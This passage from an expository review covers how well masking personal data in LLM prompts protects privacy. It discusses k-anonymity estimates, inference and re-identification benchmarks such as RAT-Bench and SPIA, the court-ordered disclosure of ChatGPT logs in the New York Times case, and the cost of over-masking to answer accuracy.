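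Each share has to be conditional on the attributes already counted. If one person in 20,000 in Tromsø is a paediatric cardiologist, multiplying this share by the 100 doctors gives 0.005 instead of 4, because every paediatric cardiologist is already a doctor. Zheng and colleagues found that this kind of mistake made up about a quarter of models' errors when the models were simply told to reason step by step. One model used 10% for the prevalence of social anxiety, although the writer was autistic and the appropriate figure for autistic people was 50%.

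The researchers tested BRANCH on 66 Reddit posts and 40 conversations with a chatbot. Human annotators had worked out the reference values from published statistics. As a check, the annotators used the same method on 100 groups of known size, and their average error was 22%. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of five of the reference value:

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | BRANCH |
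|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 55.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for BRANCH | Not tested | 56.5% |

A factor of five is a wide margin when few people match. An estimate of 10 counts as correct if the true number is anywhere between 2 and 50, so it can't establish whether a text meets a threshold of 5. Such an estimate is more useful for telling a writer whether a post fits a handful of people or a million. With BRANCH, the two larger models put k far too high, making the text look safer than it was, in 12% of cases, compared with 28% for step-by-step reasoning. In the worst example, o3-mini without BRANCH estimated that 2.5 million people matched a post that fitted only one.

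Repeating the estimate gives some warning of errors. The average of GPT-4o's five BRANCH estimates for a Reddit post was correct 86% of the time when the estimates were fairly consistent, but only 49% of the time when they varied widely.

BRANCH can also account for some domain identifiers. One text included the name of a business that only one person used, and BRANCH correctly set k to 1. Step-by-step reasoning gave a k of 250, based on the assumption that one person in 10,000 used the name. Zheng and colleagues assume a reader who already knows the circumstances, such as a friend, so a k of 1 does not mean that any stranger could identify the writer.

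There are two obstacles to using BRANCH before sending a prompt. First, the most accurate versions use hosted models, so the sender would have to disclose the text before learning whether that was safe. Llama 3.1 8B can run on the sender's side, but it was right little more than half the time. Second, the test gave every model the correct list of personal details. In practice, software would have to find them first, and any detail it missed would be left out of the multiplication, which would usually make k too high.

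### Using the estimate to rewrite prompts

In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) used a simplified version of BRANCH to improve query delegation, in which a small model on the user's side rewrites a prompt to remove private information, a stronger remote model answers it, and the small model adapts the answer to the original request. They automatically adjusted the small model's instructions to increase a combined score for the quality of the answer, the form of the rewritten prompt and the estimated k.

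They put k on a logarithmic scale:

score = log₂(k) / log₂(400 million)

The estimator uses 400 million, the paper's figure for the number of English speakers, when a text gives no better starting population. A prompt that fits one person scores 0, one that fits 1,000 people scores 0.35, and one that fits 100,000 scores 0.58. Without the logarithms, the last two would both be close to zero.

They adjusted the instructions on 166 real queries in which people disclosed something about themselves, then tested six small models on a separate set. The table gives the scores on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after the adjustment:

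| Small model | Answer quality | PII leakage | k score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 → 48 | 44 → 33 | 72 → 74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 → 67 | 29 → 11 | 95 → 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 → 83 | 25 → 36 | 96 → 94 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 27 → 46 | 55 → 62 | 94 → 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47 → 65 | 54 → 63 | 95 → 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83 → 80 | 35 → 67 | 94 → 89 |

The k score barely moved for most models, so it probably had little influence on the changes. Leakage rose for four of the six models. The combined score excluded leakage, and the k score did not make up for this omission. Qwen 2.5 7B leaked almost twice as much as before and still had a k score of 89.

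Li, Yu and Hirschberg suggest that many rewritten prompts contained either no personal details or none that public statistics could cover, so the estimator may have fallen back on the full population. Missing statistics are a serious weakness for domain identifiers. There are no public statistics on who works on Project Heron, so a prompt that mentions it might be scored as though it fitted 400 million people. They also caution that they have not calibrated their estimates against real population figures. They checked only that prompts with more PII tended to have a lower k, which they would expect from how the estimator works.

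Both studies use k as a measurement. BRANCH does not change the text, and in query delegation a language model rewrites it. The original k-anonymity rule counts matching rows in a table, so it has nothing to count in a single prompt, although Yuan and colleagues classify k-anonymity as rule-based.

### Where a group threshold fits

A group threshold makes more sense when one organisation already holds many people's texts. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) applies one to hospital records used to train a language model. Their software links each patient to every word in that patient's documents. If a word is linked to only one patient, it counts as an indirect identifier, and the model never has to predict it in training. Every word the model learns to predict therefore comes from at least two patients, and the hospital can set a higher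 minimum.

This method finds identifying words that no list of categories includes. For example, "vertebra" would count as identifying if only one patient's records contained it. But the software checks only single words or, if the hospital chooses, short phrases. If several patients' records mention Tromsø and several others mention a cardiologist, neither word is rare, even if only one patient is a cardiologist in Tromsø. The method also requires access to all the records, which the hospital has but a person sending a prompt does not.

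Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use the company's models, sets a minimum size for groups of conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations, describes each group and discards groups with too few users or conversations. A model also checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts can learn, without reading any one person's request, that many people ask for help rebooking flights.

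Unlike the airline employee, Clio has a large set of records and a custodian who can see them all. That custodian is the provider, so the threshold limits what analysts and readers of the results can learn but does not keep Brandt's details from the company that receives the prompt.

A minimum number of users also protects privacy only if the users are independent. Suppose a system publishes a description of any group with at least 20 accounts. An attacker seeking details of one person's conversation could open 19 accounts and fill them with similar conversations. If the system put all 20 accounts in one group, the group would meet the threshold, and any detail in the description that the attacker had not written would have come from the target. Instructions to omit personal details and a final check would make this attack harder, but the threshold itself would offer no protection.

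Members of a group can also share a secret. If 30 airline employees ask about Project Heron, their conversations meet the same threshold, but a description of the group could still reveal the codename without identifying any of them. This is a homogeneity attack in which the shared value is a codename rather than a diagnosis.

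## What correct masking leaves: indirect identifiers and inference

Suppose the airline solves every detection problem described so far. Its list covers names, booking codes, dates and project codenames, and its detector finds them all. The list leaves cities readable because the model may need to know which airport a passenger uses. The provider receives:

> Reply to PERSON_1, booking BOOKING_1. She is the only paediatric cardiologist in Tromsø and must move her DATE_1 flight because of chemotherapy. Do not mention PROJECT_1.

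Masking removed all four listed items, so recall on them is 100%. But "the only paediatric cardiologist in Tromsø" still describes one person. A reader could probably find her name on a hospital website within minutes, and would then know that she is having chemotherapy.

Adding cities to the list would help only partly. The phrase "the only paediatric cardiologist in PLACE_1" still limits the search to places with one such doctor. If the provider knows which airline sent the prompt, it can also rule out every city the airline doesn't serve.

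### Combinations, inferences and private content

Three kinds of information can remain in a prompt after software has masked everything on its list:

| What remains | Example | Why a detector leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of indirect identifiers | "Paediatric cardiologist" with "Tromsø" | Many people share each detail, so neither looks identifying alone |
| A fact that a reader can infer | That Brandt probably has cancer | The word "cancer" is not in the prompt |
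| Private content that identifies nobody | "We will close the Bodø base in May" | It contains no personal details |

A reader can also infer something the software has masked. Suppose the airline masks "Tromsø", but the employee pastes in an email where Brandt mentions that the sun had not risen for weeks when she fell ill. Her remark contains no place name to mask, but it puts her north of the Arctic Circle, where few hospitals employ a paediatric cardiologist.

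Making the people in a prompt harder to identify does not protect the plan to close a base. A competitor or a trade union could use that information even if nobody could connect the sentence with a person.

### The inference attack

Staab and colleagues (2024) introduced the form of inference attack that later tests use. Their attacker is a language model that has no prior information about the writer. The attack has three steps:

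1. The attacker gives the model a text and a list of attributes, such as age, city and occupation.
2. The model looks for clues and guesses a value for each attribute.
3. In a test, the evaluator compares the guesses with the true values. A correct guess scores 1, a less precise one such as "California" for "Los Angeles" scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0.

A person could make many of the same guesses but would need time to read each text. Someone who has stolen a million prompts can use a model to run the attack on all of them.

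Masking names and places does not stop an attacker from inferring personal attributes from the rest of the text. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 follow-up by Staab and colleagues, in which an attacker could still infer 66.3% of personal attributes after a tool based on named-entity recognition had processed the text.

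### From guesses to re-identification

Some details narrow down a person's identity far more than others. Suppose a text mentions an American's gender and full date of birth, and one tool misses only the gender while another misses only the date. Both tools have 50% recall, but about 170 million Americans share the person's gender, while only about 11,600 share the date of birth if birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years.

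Combining details narrows the group further, as in the estimate for Tromsø. In Rhode Island, which has about 1.1 million people, only about 19 would share a given date of birth and gender.

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, built a test that takes these differences into account. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose five of nine indirect identifiers at random: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship.
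2. They draw a real person's record from a public sample of US census data. They keep it only if those five details would give more than a 90% chance of picking out the right person in the whole US population.
3. They add one invented direct identifier, which may be a name, address, email address, phone number, Social Security number or payment card number.
4. GPT-4.1 writes a text that conveys these details, in the form of a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting.
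5. An anonymisation tool processes the text.
6. GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, guesses the details from what remains.

If the attacker recovers the direct identifier, the person counts as re-identified. Otherwise, a statistical model uses the correctly guessed indirect identifiers to estimate the chance of picking out the right person. A chance above 20%, which corresponds to fewer than five people fitting the description, also counts as re-identification. This applies the k-anonymity threshold of five to the whole population.

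The texts mention the details in one of three ways. A standard mention uses the normal form. A non-standard mention uses slang, odd formatting or partial masking. An implied mention gives only contextual clues. Krčo and colleagues used implied mentions only for indirect identifiers, because context cannot realistically imply a phone number.

### What twelve tools left behind

The main test used 100 people. The table gives the percentage whom the attacker re-identified after each tool had processed the text:

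| Tool | Standard | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure's PII detection | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Scrubadub | 37 | 89 | 29 |
| GLiNER | 67 | 71 | 28 |
| UniNER | 41 | 81 | 37 |
| Textwash | 39 | 55 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's prompt | 48 | 64 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's prompt | 37 | 72 | 21 |
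| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45 | 76 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36 | 63 | 25 |

The first six tools rely on NER, some with patterns as well. Five others are language models, each given one of two published prompts. Anthropic's prompt is a general instruction to remove identifying information, whereas Rescriber's lists the types to remove. The twelfth tool, TEM, randomly replaces words with similar ones and did worst, averaging 88% over the standard and non-standard texts.

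The standard texts are the most similar to the correctly masked airline prompt. Most tools removed the direct identifiers from these texts, and Krčo and colleagues found that the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. Presidio still left 41 people in 100 identifiable. Azure left only 22, partly by removing a lot of harmless text, as the next section discusses.

NER-based tools such as Presidio and Scrubadub missed phone numbers and names written in non-standard forms, so direct identifiers became the main source of re-identification for these tools. Language models handled these mentions better, but the re-identification rate for GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt still rose from 26% to 58%.

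The figures for implied mentions are low mainly because the attack often failed even on unmasked text, where it re-identified only 32% of people. Presidio reduced this to 30%, so it prevented at most about one in sixteen of the successful attacks. Azure and GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt prevented a third or more. Differences of a few points may be due to chance in a sample of 100. This may explain why the rate was higher after masking with UniNER (37%) and Gemini (33%), since there is no obvious reason why masking would help the attacker.

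Longer texts are riskier because they contain more identifiers. In a separate experiment with only direct identifiers in standard form, TEM missed 33% when each text contained one. If a tool misses each identifier independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of n identifiers survives is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 0.33 and n = 5, the formula gives 86%; Krčo and colleagues measured 94%. GPT-4.1 missed 1% of single identifiers, so the formula would give about 5% for five identifiers. Even when texts contained nine indirect identifiers and no direct ones, the attacker re-identified 60% of people after Presidio had processed the text.

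Presidio also did much worse outside English. On standard mentions in a smaller set of 50 profiles, its re-identification rate was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. Azure stayed between 14% and 16%, and GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt between 24% and 26%.

### One anonymiser, four lists

The most revealing comparison in RAT-Bench keeps the software the same and changes only its list of attributes. The software is an iterative anonymiser that Staab and colleagues published in 2025. It uses their inference attack as a defence:

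1. A language model tries to infer each attribute on a list from the text.
2. A second model call rewrites the text to remove the clues behind successful guesses.
3. The process repeats on the new text.

For example, the software has instructions to look for an occupation only if the list includes occupation. If it does, the first step might infer from "paediatric cardiologist" that Brandt is a doctor, and the second might replace the phrase with "professional".

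Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both steps and ran the anonymiser with four lists:

| List of attributes | Standard | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 types used in the test | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's general and US lists | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No masking | 100% | 98% | 32% |

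The attacker re-identified 2% of people from standard mentions when the language model masked text using the right list, and 56% when the same model and method used Presidio's list. The second result is no better than that of Presidio itself, which left 41% identifiable in the main test. A powerful language model therefore has the same weakness as a rule-based detector if it works from the same incomplete list.

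Presidio's list has no category for gender, marital status, education, employment or occupation. Its labels are also less specific than the test's. For example, it includes dates in general, and a model asked to hide a "date" may detect fewer clues to someone's date of birth. Krčo and colleagues do not report how much each of these differences contributed.

The 2% is a best case that a company could not expect to match. The anonymiser had the exact list of attributes the attacker would be scored on, and it tested its output against the same model that later attacked the text. A different attacker might notice other clues. The percentages are all even numbers, which suggests that this test used 50 people, so 2% would be one person.

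For privacy alone, a company that does not know what an attacker will look for is much safer including too many attributes than too few. Adding ten unnecessary attributes, as in the second list, raised the rate for standard mentions from 2% to 8%, or by three people if there were 50. Leaving out ten relevant ones raised it to 44%.

### Limits of the synthetic texts

RAT-Bench takes its combinations of indirect identifiers from real people, but GPT-4.1 wrote every text. Some features of the test make masking look worse than it would be in ordinary use:

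- Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people whose details made them easy to single out, and instructed GPT-4.1 to include those details. Many real prompts contain nothing that would identify anyone, so the 41% for Presidio is not the share of all prompts that remain identifiable.
- The score uses only the attacker's correct guesses. A real attacker would not know which guesses were wrong and might search for a divorced teacher when the person was a married nurse.
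- Any recovered direct identifier counts as certain re-identification, even a name that thousands of people share.
- The attacker never has to find the person. Even if only two people fit, someone still needs a data source that links those details to their names.

Other features of the test make masking look more effective. It has nine indirect identifiers, though real conversations can contain many more, and none of the nine resembles Brandt's treatment or the date of her flight. The attacker also had only the text and could not search the web, where "the only paediatric cardiologist in Tromsø" would be easy to look up.

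The results also depend on which model is used as the attacker. Krčo and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 after finding that GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes. Such refusals offer little protection against someone who can choose another model, and a more capable model that didn't refuse would probably infer more from implied mentions. However, some clues may have been easy for GPT-4.1 because it had written them.

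These limits affect the absolute percentages more than the comparison between lists. All four versions of the iterative anonymiser were tested on the same kind of text against the same attacker, so the artificial writing can't easily explain the gap between 2% and 56%. Real texts are still needed to measure how often a particular company's prompts would identify someone.

### Counting what a reader can infer about each person

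Oh and colleagues' test, SPIA, combines 144 real judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with 531 artificial online texts. Together these mention 1,712 people. Annotators recorded 7,040 facts that a reader could learn or infer about them, in 15 categories such as name, age, occupation and relationship status.

Whereas span recall counts hidden pieces of text, SPIA measures how many facts about each person an attacker can no longer work out. For example, take this invented text, after software has masked the name and the city:

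> PERSON_1 is the only paediatric cardiologist in PLACE_1. Her husband will travel with her.

If the test's list of spans contains only the name and the city, recall is 100%. But if the annotators recorded five facts about Brandt (name, city, sex, occupation and relationship status) and two about her husband (sex and relationship status), the attacker can still infer three of hers and both of his.

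SPIA summarises this in two ways. The collective protection rate pools the facts about everyone:

CPR = 1 − (facts still inferred) / (facts in the original) = 1 − 5/7 = 29%

The individual protection rate is the average of each person's protection. Brandt's protection is 2/5, or 40%, and her husband's is 0%, so the rate is 20%. Evaluating only Brandt would give 40%.

Oh and colleagues tested four methods: an NER model, a language model told to redact listed types, paraphrasing by a language model, and the iterative anonymiser from Staab and colleagues. They ran each of the last three with six language models, for a total of 19 setups, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker. Even where software had masked more than 90% of the spans, protection against inference fell as low as 33%.

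They also found that software designed to protect one main person, such as the applicant in a court case, left the other people in the document substantially more exposed. Prompts often concern several people too, so the airline employee's masking software might hide the passenger's details but leave a travelling companion's readable.

SPIA has the same weakness that Krčo and colleagues criticise in recall: it gives every fact the same weight, so inferring someone's sex counts as much as inferring a passport number. It therefore measures how much a reader can learn about a person, not how many people would fit those facts, and the 33% does not mean that the attacker re-identified 67% of people. The court judgments are also public, so the attacker may have recognised some cases from its training data.

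The methods' ranking does not seem to depend much on the attacker. When Oh and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the rank correlation between the results was above 0.98. This supports comparisons between methods, though a stronger attacker could still lower all the protection rates.

### Anonymous and pseudonymous data in law

Most privacy laws cover pseudonymous data but not anonymous data. As Krčo and colleagues explain, the GDPR treats data as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person from it, directly or indirectly. Removing the direct identifiers makes data pseudonymous, but the law still covers it while the person remains identifiable. California's privacy law calls data that meets a similar standard "de-identified", and UK guidance on health data uses a minimum group size of five. By these standards, the masked airline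 prompt is pseudonymous at best, because the airline can restore Brandt's name from its lookup table and a reader without the table can identify her from her occupation and city.

### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit has tested how well removing identifiers protects privacy in real conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. To find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, the Times and other publishers asked for records of users' conversations. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024.

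A sender whose threat model covers intruders and curious staff at the provider can easily overlook the lawyers, who would receive these conversations by court order. The sample came from consumer accounts and, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), did not affect customers of its business products or its API, the interface through which companies' software sends prompts. Prompts an airline sent through the API would have been outside the sample, but a passenger's details could have been in it if an employee had pasted them into a personal account.

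OpenAI ran the conversations through a de-identification process before handing them over, which it said was meant to remove personally identifiable information and other sensitive items such as passwords. Unlike masking software on a sender's computer, this process began only after OpenAI had received and stored the original text.

In a court filing of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) said that the process removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but that OpenAI had not designed it to remove information that is private without directly identifying anyone, such as confidential source code, trading strategies, medical details and financial information. The process would presumably remove Brandt's name from an unmasked copy of the airline prompt but leave the mention of her chemotherapy.

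The filing also warns that readers might work out who some of the users were. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one woman from her searches.

OpenAI had an interest in stressing these limits because it was trying to prevent the disclosure. Its public account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, is more reassuring and describes the process as intended to remove or mask PII "and other private information". But OpenAI supported its argument in court with two sworn statements, and RAT-Bench and SPIA measure the same limits it described there.

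OpenAI proposed a narrower search in which the parties would look for conversations that contained text from the publishers' articles, and OpenAI would hand over only those. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, automatic classifiers would identify what people used ChatGPT for, without revealing what they wrote.

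Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that conversations unrelated to the publishers could still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence relied partly on how people used ChatGPT in general. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

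Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but considered it adequately protected. According to the National Law Review, he relied on three safeguards: a sample cut from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of PII, and a protective order that restricts who may see the material. He did not have to decide whether de-identification alone made the conversations anonymous.

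OpenAI had also cited an earlier case in which an appeals court objected to the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls without a check for relevance. Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, as quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. Stein reasoned that their privacy interest was therefore weaker than that of people whose calls investigators had secretly recorded. This reasoning applies poorly to someone like Brandt, whose details another person typed in.

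The de-identification then became part of the dispute. The publishers gave their account in a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. It made them with an AI tool to which it had added further layers. OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but Wang called the result "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". She put the number of conversations at 15.4 million, which would mean an average of more than 1,200 redactions in each.

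OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that this version still hides some of their own names and web domains, which they need to search it. No one has published a test of how many users a reader could identify from either version of the sample.

OpenAI says that it has complied with the order, so the publishers' outside lawyers and technical experts now have access to the conversations under the court's restrictions. In their July motion, also covered in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that it had deleted or withheld other evidence. No ruling on that request appears to have been reported. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,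 against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle the main copyright question without a trial.

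## Over-masking and its cost to the answer

OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations, which Judge Wang called unusable, is an extreme case of over-masking, in which software hides text that readers need. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison of masking designs, distinguishes this error, which harms the answer, from a leak, which harms privacy. In its example, a service turns résumés into job profiles. If the detector mistakes the skill "pallet jack" for a person's name, the profile loses part of the applicant's experience.

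Reducing one error can increase the other. Azure's low re-identification rate in RAT-Bench, for example, came partly from removing harmless text.

### A question that masking makes unanswerable

The airline employee's original prompt survives masking well because the letter only has to repeat the hidden details. Masking does more damage when the answer depends on them. Suppose the employee asks:

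> Today is 10 March. Ngozi Brandt wants to move her 14 March flight, but her husband, Emeka Brandt, will keep his seat. Changes are free up to seven days before departure. Does she have to pay, and whose ticket do I reissue?

The flight leaves in four days, so she has to pay, and the employee should reissue Ngozi's ticket. With names and dates masked, the provider receives:

> Today is DATE_1. PERSON_1 wants to move her DATE_2 flight, but her husband, PERSON_2, will keep his seat. Changes are free up to seven days before departure. Does she have to pay, and whose ticket do I reissue?

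The model can still work out whose ticket to reissue, but it can't tell whether four days or forty separate the two dates.

Suppose the software gives everyone called Brandt the placeholder PERSON_1. The model may answer "Reissue PERSON_1's ticket", but the lookup table can return only one name. If that name is Emeka Brandt, the employee will reissue the wrong ticket.

Beskorovainyi (2026) reports in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* that an early version of the paper's masking tool merged a landlord and a tenant with the same surname into one party. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice it. The tool now compares every part of a name and the person's gender, and gives an unclear mention its own placeholder. This keeps two people apart but can split one person into two.

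### Why software hides too much or loses track

One cause of over-masking is a pattern that is broader than the information it is meant to protect. Presidio has a category for dates but none for dates of birth. In Jathanna's test, it found every date of birth, but only 51% of the dates it marked were dates of birth.

Over-masking also happens because the same words can be public or private depending on context. "Wyoming" is harmless in a question about the state's tax benefits but personal in "Revanth lives in Wyoming". Jathanna's software leaves a place name readable if it appears only in clauses that begin with phrases such as "what is" or "tell me about". Phone numbers have the same problem, because the digits alone don't show whether a number is an official service line or a customer's personal number. *ReCoPII* (2026), a method for building training data, uses the surrounding text to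 distinguish them.

Software can also detect every name correctly and still lose the links between them. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, define three such errors for software that replaces names with invented ones:

- A collision gives two people the same substitute.
- Fragmentation gives one person several substitutes within a document.
- Drift gives one person different substitutes in different documents.

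The software ignores titles and capital letters, so it matches "Dr. Weber" with "weber" but not "Weber" with "Kay Weber". In a collection of company emails, the drift rate for people was 37.7% and the collision rate for organisations was 17.3%. Looser matching would reduce drift but would more often treat different people with the same surname as one person.

### Numbers in mathematics tutoring

Ambiguous numbers cause the most trouble in texts that contain many of them. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 tutoring sessions that a company had masked with Presidio and its own rules. About 65% of the 4,648 masked messages contained a false detection. In one, the software apparently mistook the decimals in the answer to 9351 / 7 for a driving licence number. It also hid the names of characters in word problems, such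 as "If Alex has 5 apples", though this does less damage to the lesson. Despite this over-masking, the system missed 159 real names, so the chats were still not safe.

The researchers filled the gaps with plausible text to create a benchmark, MathEd-PII, and tested detectors on it. Presidio had a recall of 0.747 but a precision of only 0.254, which fell to 0.142 in mathematical passages. Its F1 was 0.379. Three language models did much better, whichever of three prompts they received:

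| Model | F1, basic prompt | F1, told that the chats are about mathematics | F1, told which passages are mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.818 | 0.796 | 0.821 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.758 |

Most of the gain came from using a language model at all, although Zhou and colleagues stress the value of prompts that explain the context. Labelling the mathematical passages raised Claude's precision from 0.911 to 0.934 and left its recall at 0.730. It helped Gemini slightly more within those passages, where F1 rose from 0.680 to 0.705. The general hint about mathematics lowered F1 for two of the three models.

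A company could also prevent much of the over-masking by changing Presidio's settings. Presidio made about 4,360 false detections, including 3,386 labelled as dates and 344 as driving licences, although the chats contained almost no real examples of either. Based on the published counts, switching off these two categories would lose about three correct detections but raise precision to about 0.70 and F1 to about 0.72, close to GPT-5.2 with the basic prompt. A tutoring company could foresee that its chats would contain many numbers and few driving licences.

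The benchmark may favour language models. The original chats were no longer available, so a language model judged which of the company's redactions were correct and invented the replacement text. Researchers reviewed a sample of its work and refined its instructions.

### What hidden names and numbers cost in accuracy

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) directly measured how masking affects answers. They gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without masking. Their software replaced each name, place, amount and similar item with a numbered placeholder such as LOC-1, then restored the originals in the answers before scoring.

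The table gives scores before and after masking:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Teuken-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answers from retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.31 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
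| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.70 → 0.63 |

On the six benchmarks not listed separately, no model lost more than 0.05. RGB accounts for more than half of the average loss for every model. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several documents and ignore irrelevant ones, and each input mentions about 35 different entities. But in general, Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of entities and the loss.

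They conclude that more capable models depend more on specific names, because Qwen and GPT-4o mini lost the most points. However, each of the five models lost between 8% and 11% of its own average score. Teuken may have lost fewer points mainly because it started with a lower score.

In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with LOC-1 and LOC-2, and the model, which had answered the original question correctly, chose a wrong option. Another question gave the euro's value as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today. With both amounts hidden, the model concluded that the euro had fallen. As with the two flight dates, numbered placeholders show that two values differ but not which is larger.

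Masking raised TruthfulQA scores for four of the five models. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in the questions trigger false associations from training, and that placeholders prevent this. But masking could also make a correct answer wrong there. Asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, a model correctly chose the United Kingdom. When "Europe" was masked, it replied with a placeholder it had made up.

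Telling GPT-4o mini that the prompt was anonymised, in either a short or a long note, made no consistent difference, but the form of the replacement mattered more. On MuSR, the model scored 0.73 without masking in this comparison, 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with unnumbered labels, such as CITY for every city, and 0.52 with the same marker for every entity. A MuSR problem mentions about nine entities, nearly eight times each, so a model that can't tell them apart has little information to reason from. Consistent random strings, such as Xj92Lp for London, did about as well as numbered placeholders or slightly worse.

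Masking only personal information would harm answers less than these results suggest, since neither the Sun nor Europe is private. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle placeholders better, though no model can tell which of two hidden amounts is larger.

Masking does little harm to an answer that doesn't depend on who was involved or where. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a court would find a human rights violation, then tested them on masked judgments with an average of 86 private items each. The best classifier scored 0.86 on the original texts and between 0.84 and 0.86 on the masked ones. Masking seems to harm answers to open-ended requests more. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a model acting as judge rated the answer to the unmasked prompt better in 75% to 80% of comparisons. These percentages don't measure how much better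 it was.

### Consistent placeholders and realistic substitutes

Software can replace a real name with an invented one, such as Ashley Wise, instead of a placeholder like PERSON_1, and put the real name back afterwards. Jathanna found that prompts with such substitutes were more similar to the originals than prompts with Presidio's placeholders, scoring 94.85% against 81.59% on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. Jathanna applied BERTScore to the prompts and not to the answers, so the scores don't measure whether a model answered correctly. If software replaced the city in a request for restaurants, the prompt would still score well, but the reply would be useless.

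Albanese and colleagues ran a small test of how masking affects answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 0.96 with realistic substitutes, 0.52 with Presidio and 0.36 with Google's service. But the researchers restored the original values only for methods that used substitutes, which put placeholders at a disadvantage.

Maier and colleagues made a fairer comparison by replacing exactly the same spans in both versions. The result depended on the task:

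- When software had to find the names in a medical letter, its output agreed with the output for the original text at 0.611 with substitutes and 0.004 with placeholders, because it did not recognise PERSON as a name.
- When software had to identify the sections of a letter, its score fell from 0.749 by 0.072 with substitutes and by only 0.038 with placeholders.

The placeholders had no numbers, so every person's name in a letter became PERSON. Numbered placeholders might have worked better on tasks that involve several people. On court judgments, agreement on names also depended on how much the software masked. It was 0.478 when the software replaced every span that any of 15 detectors had marked, and 0.898 when it replaced only those that at least eight had marked.

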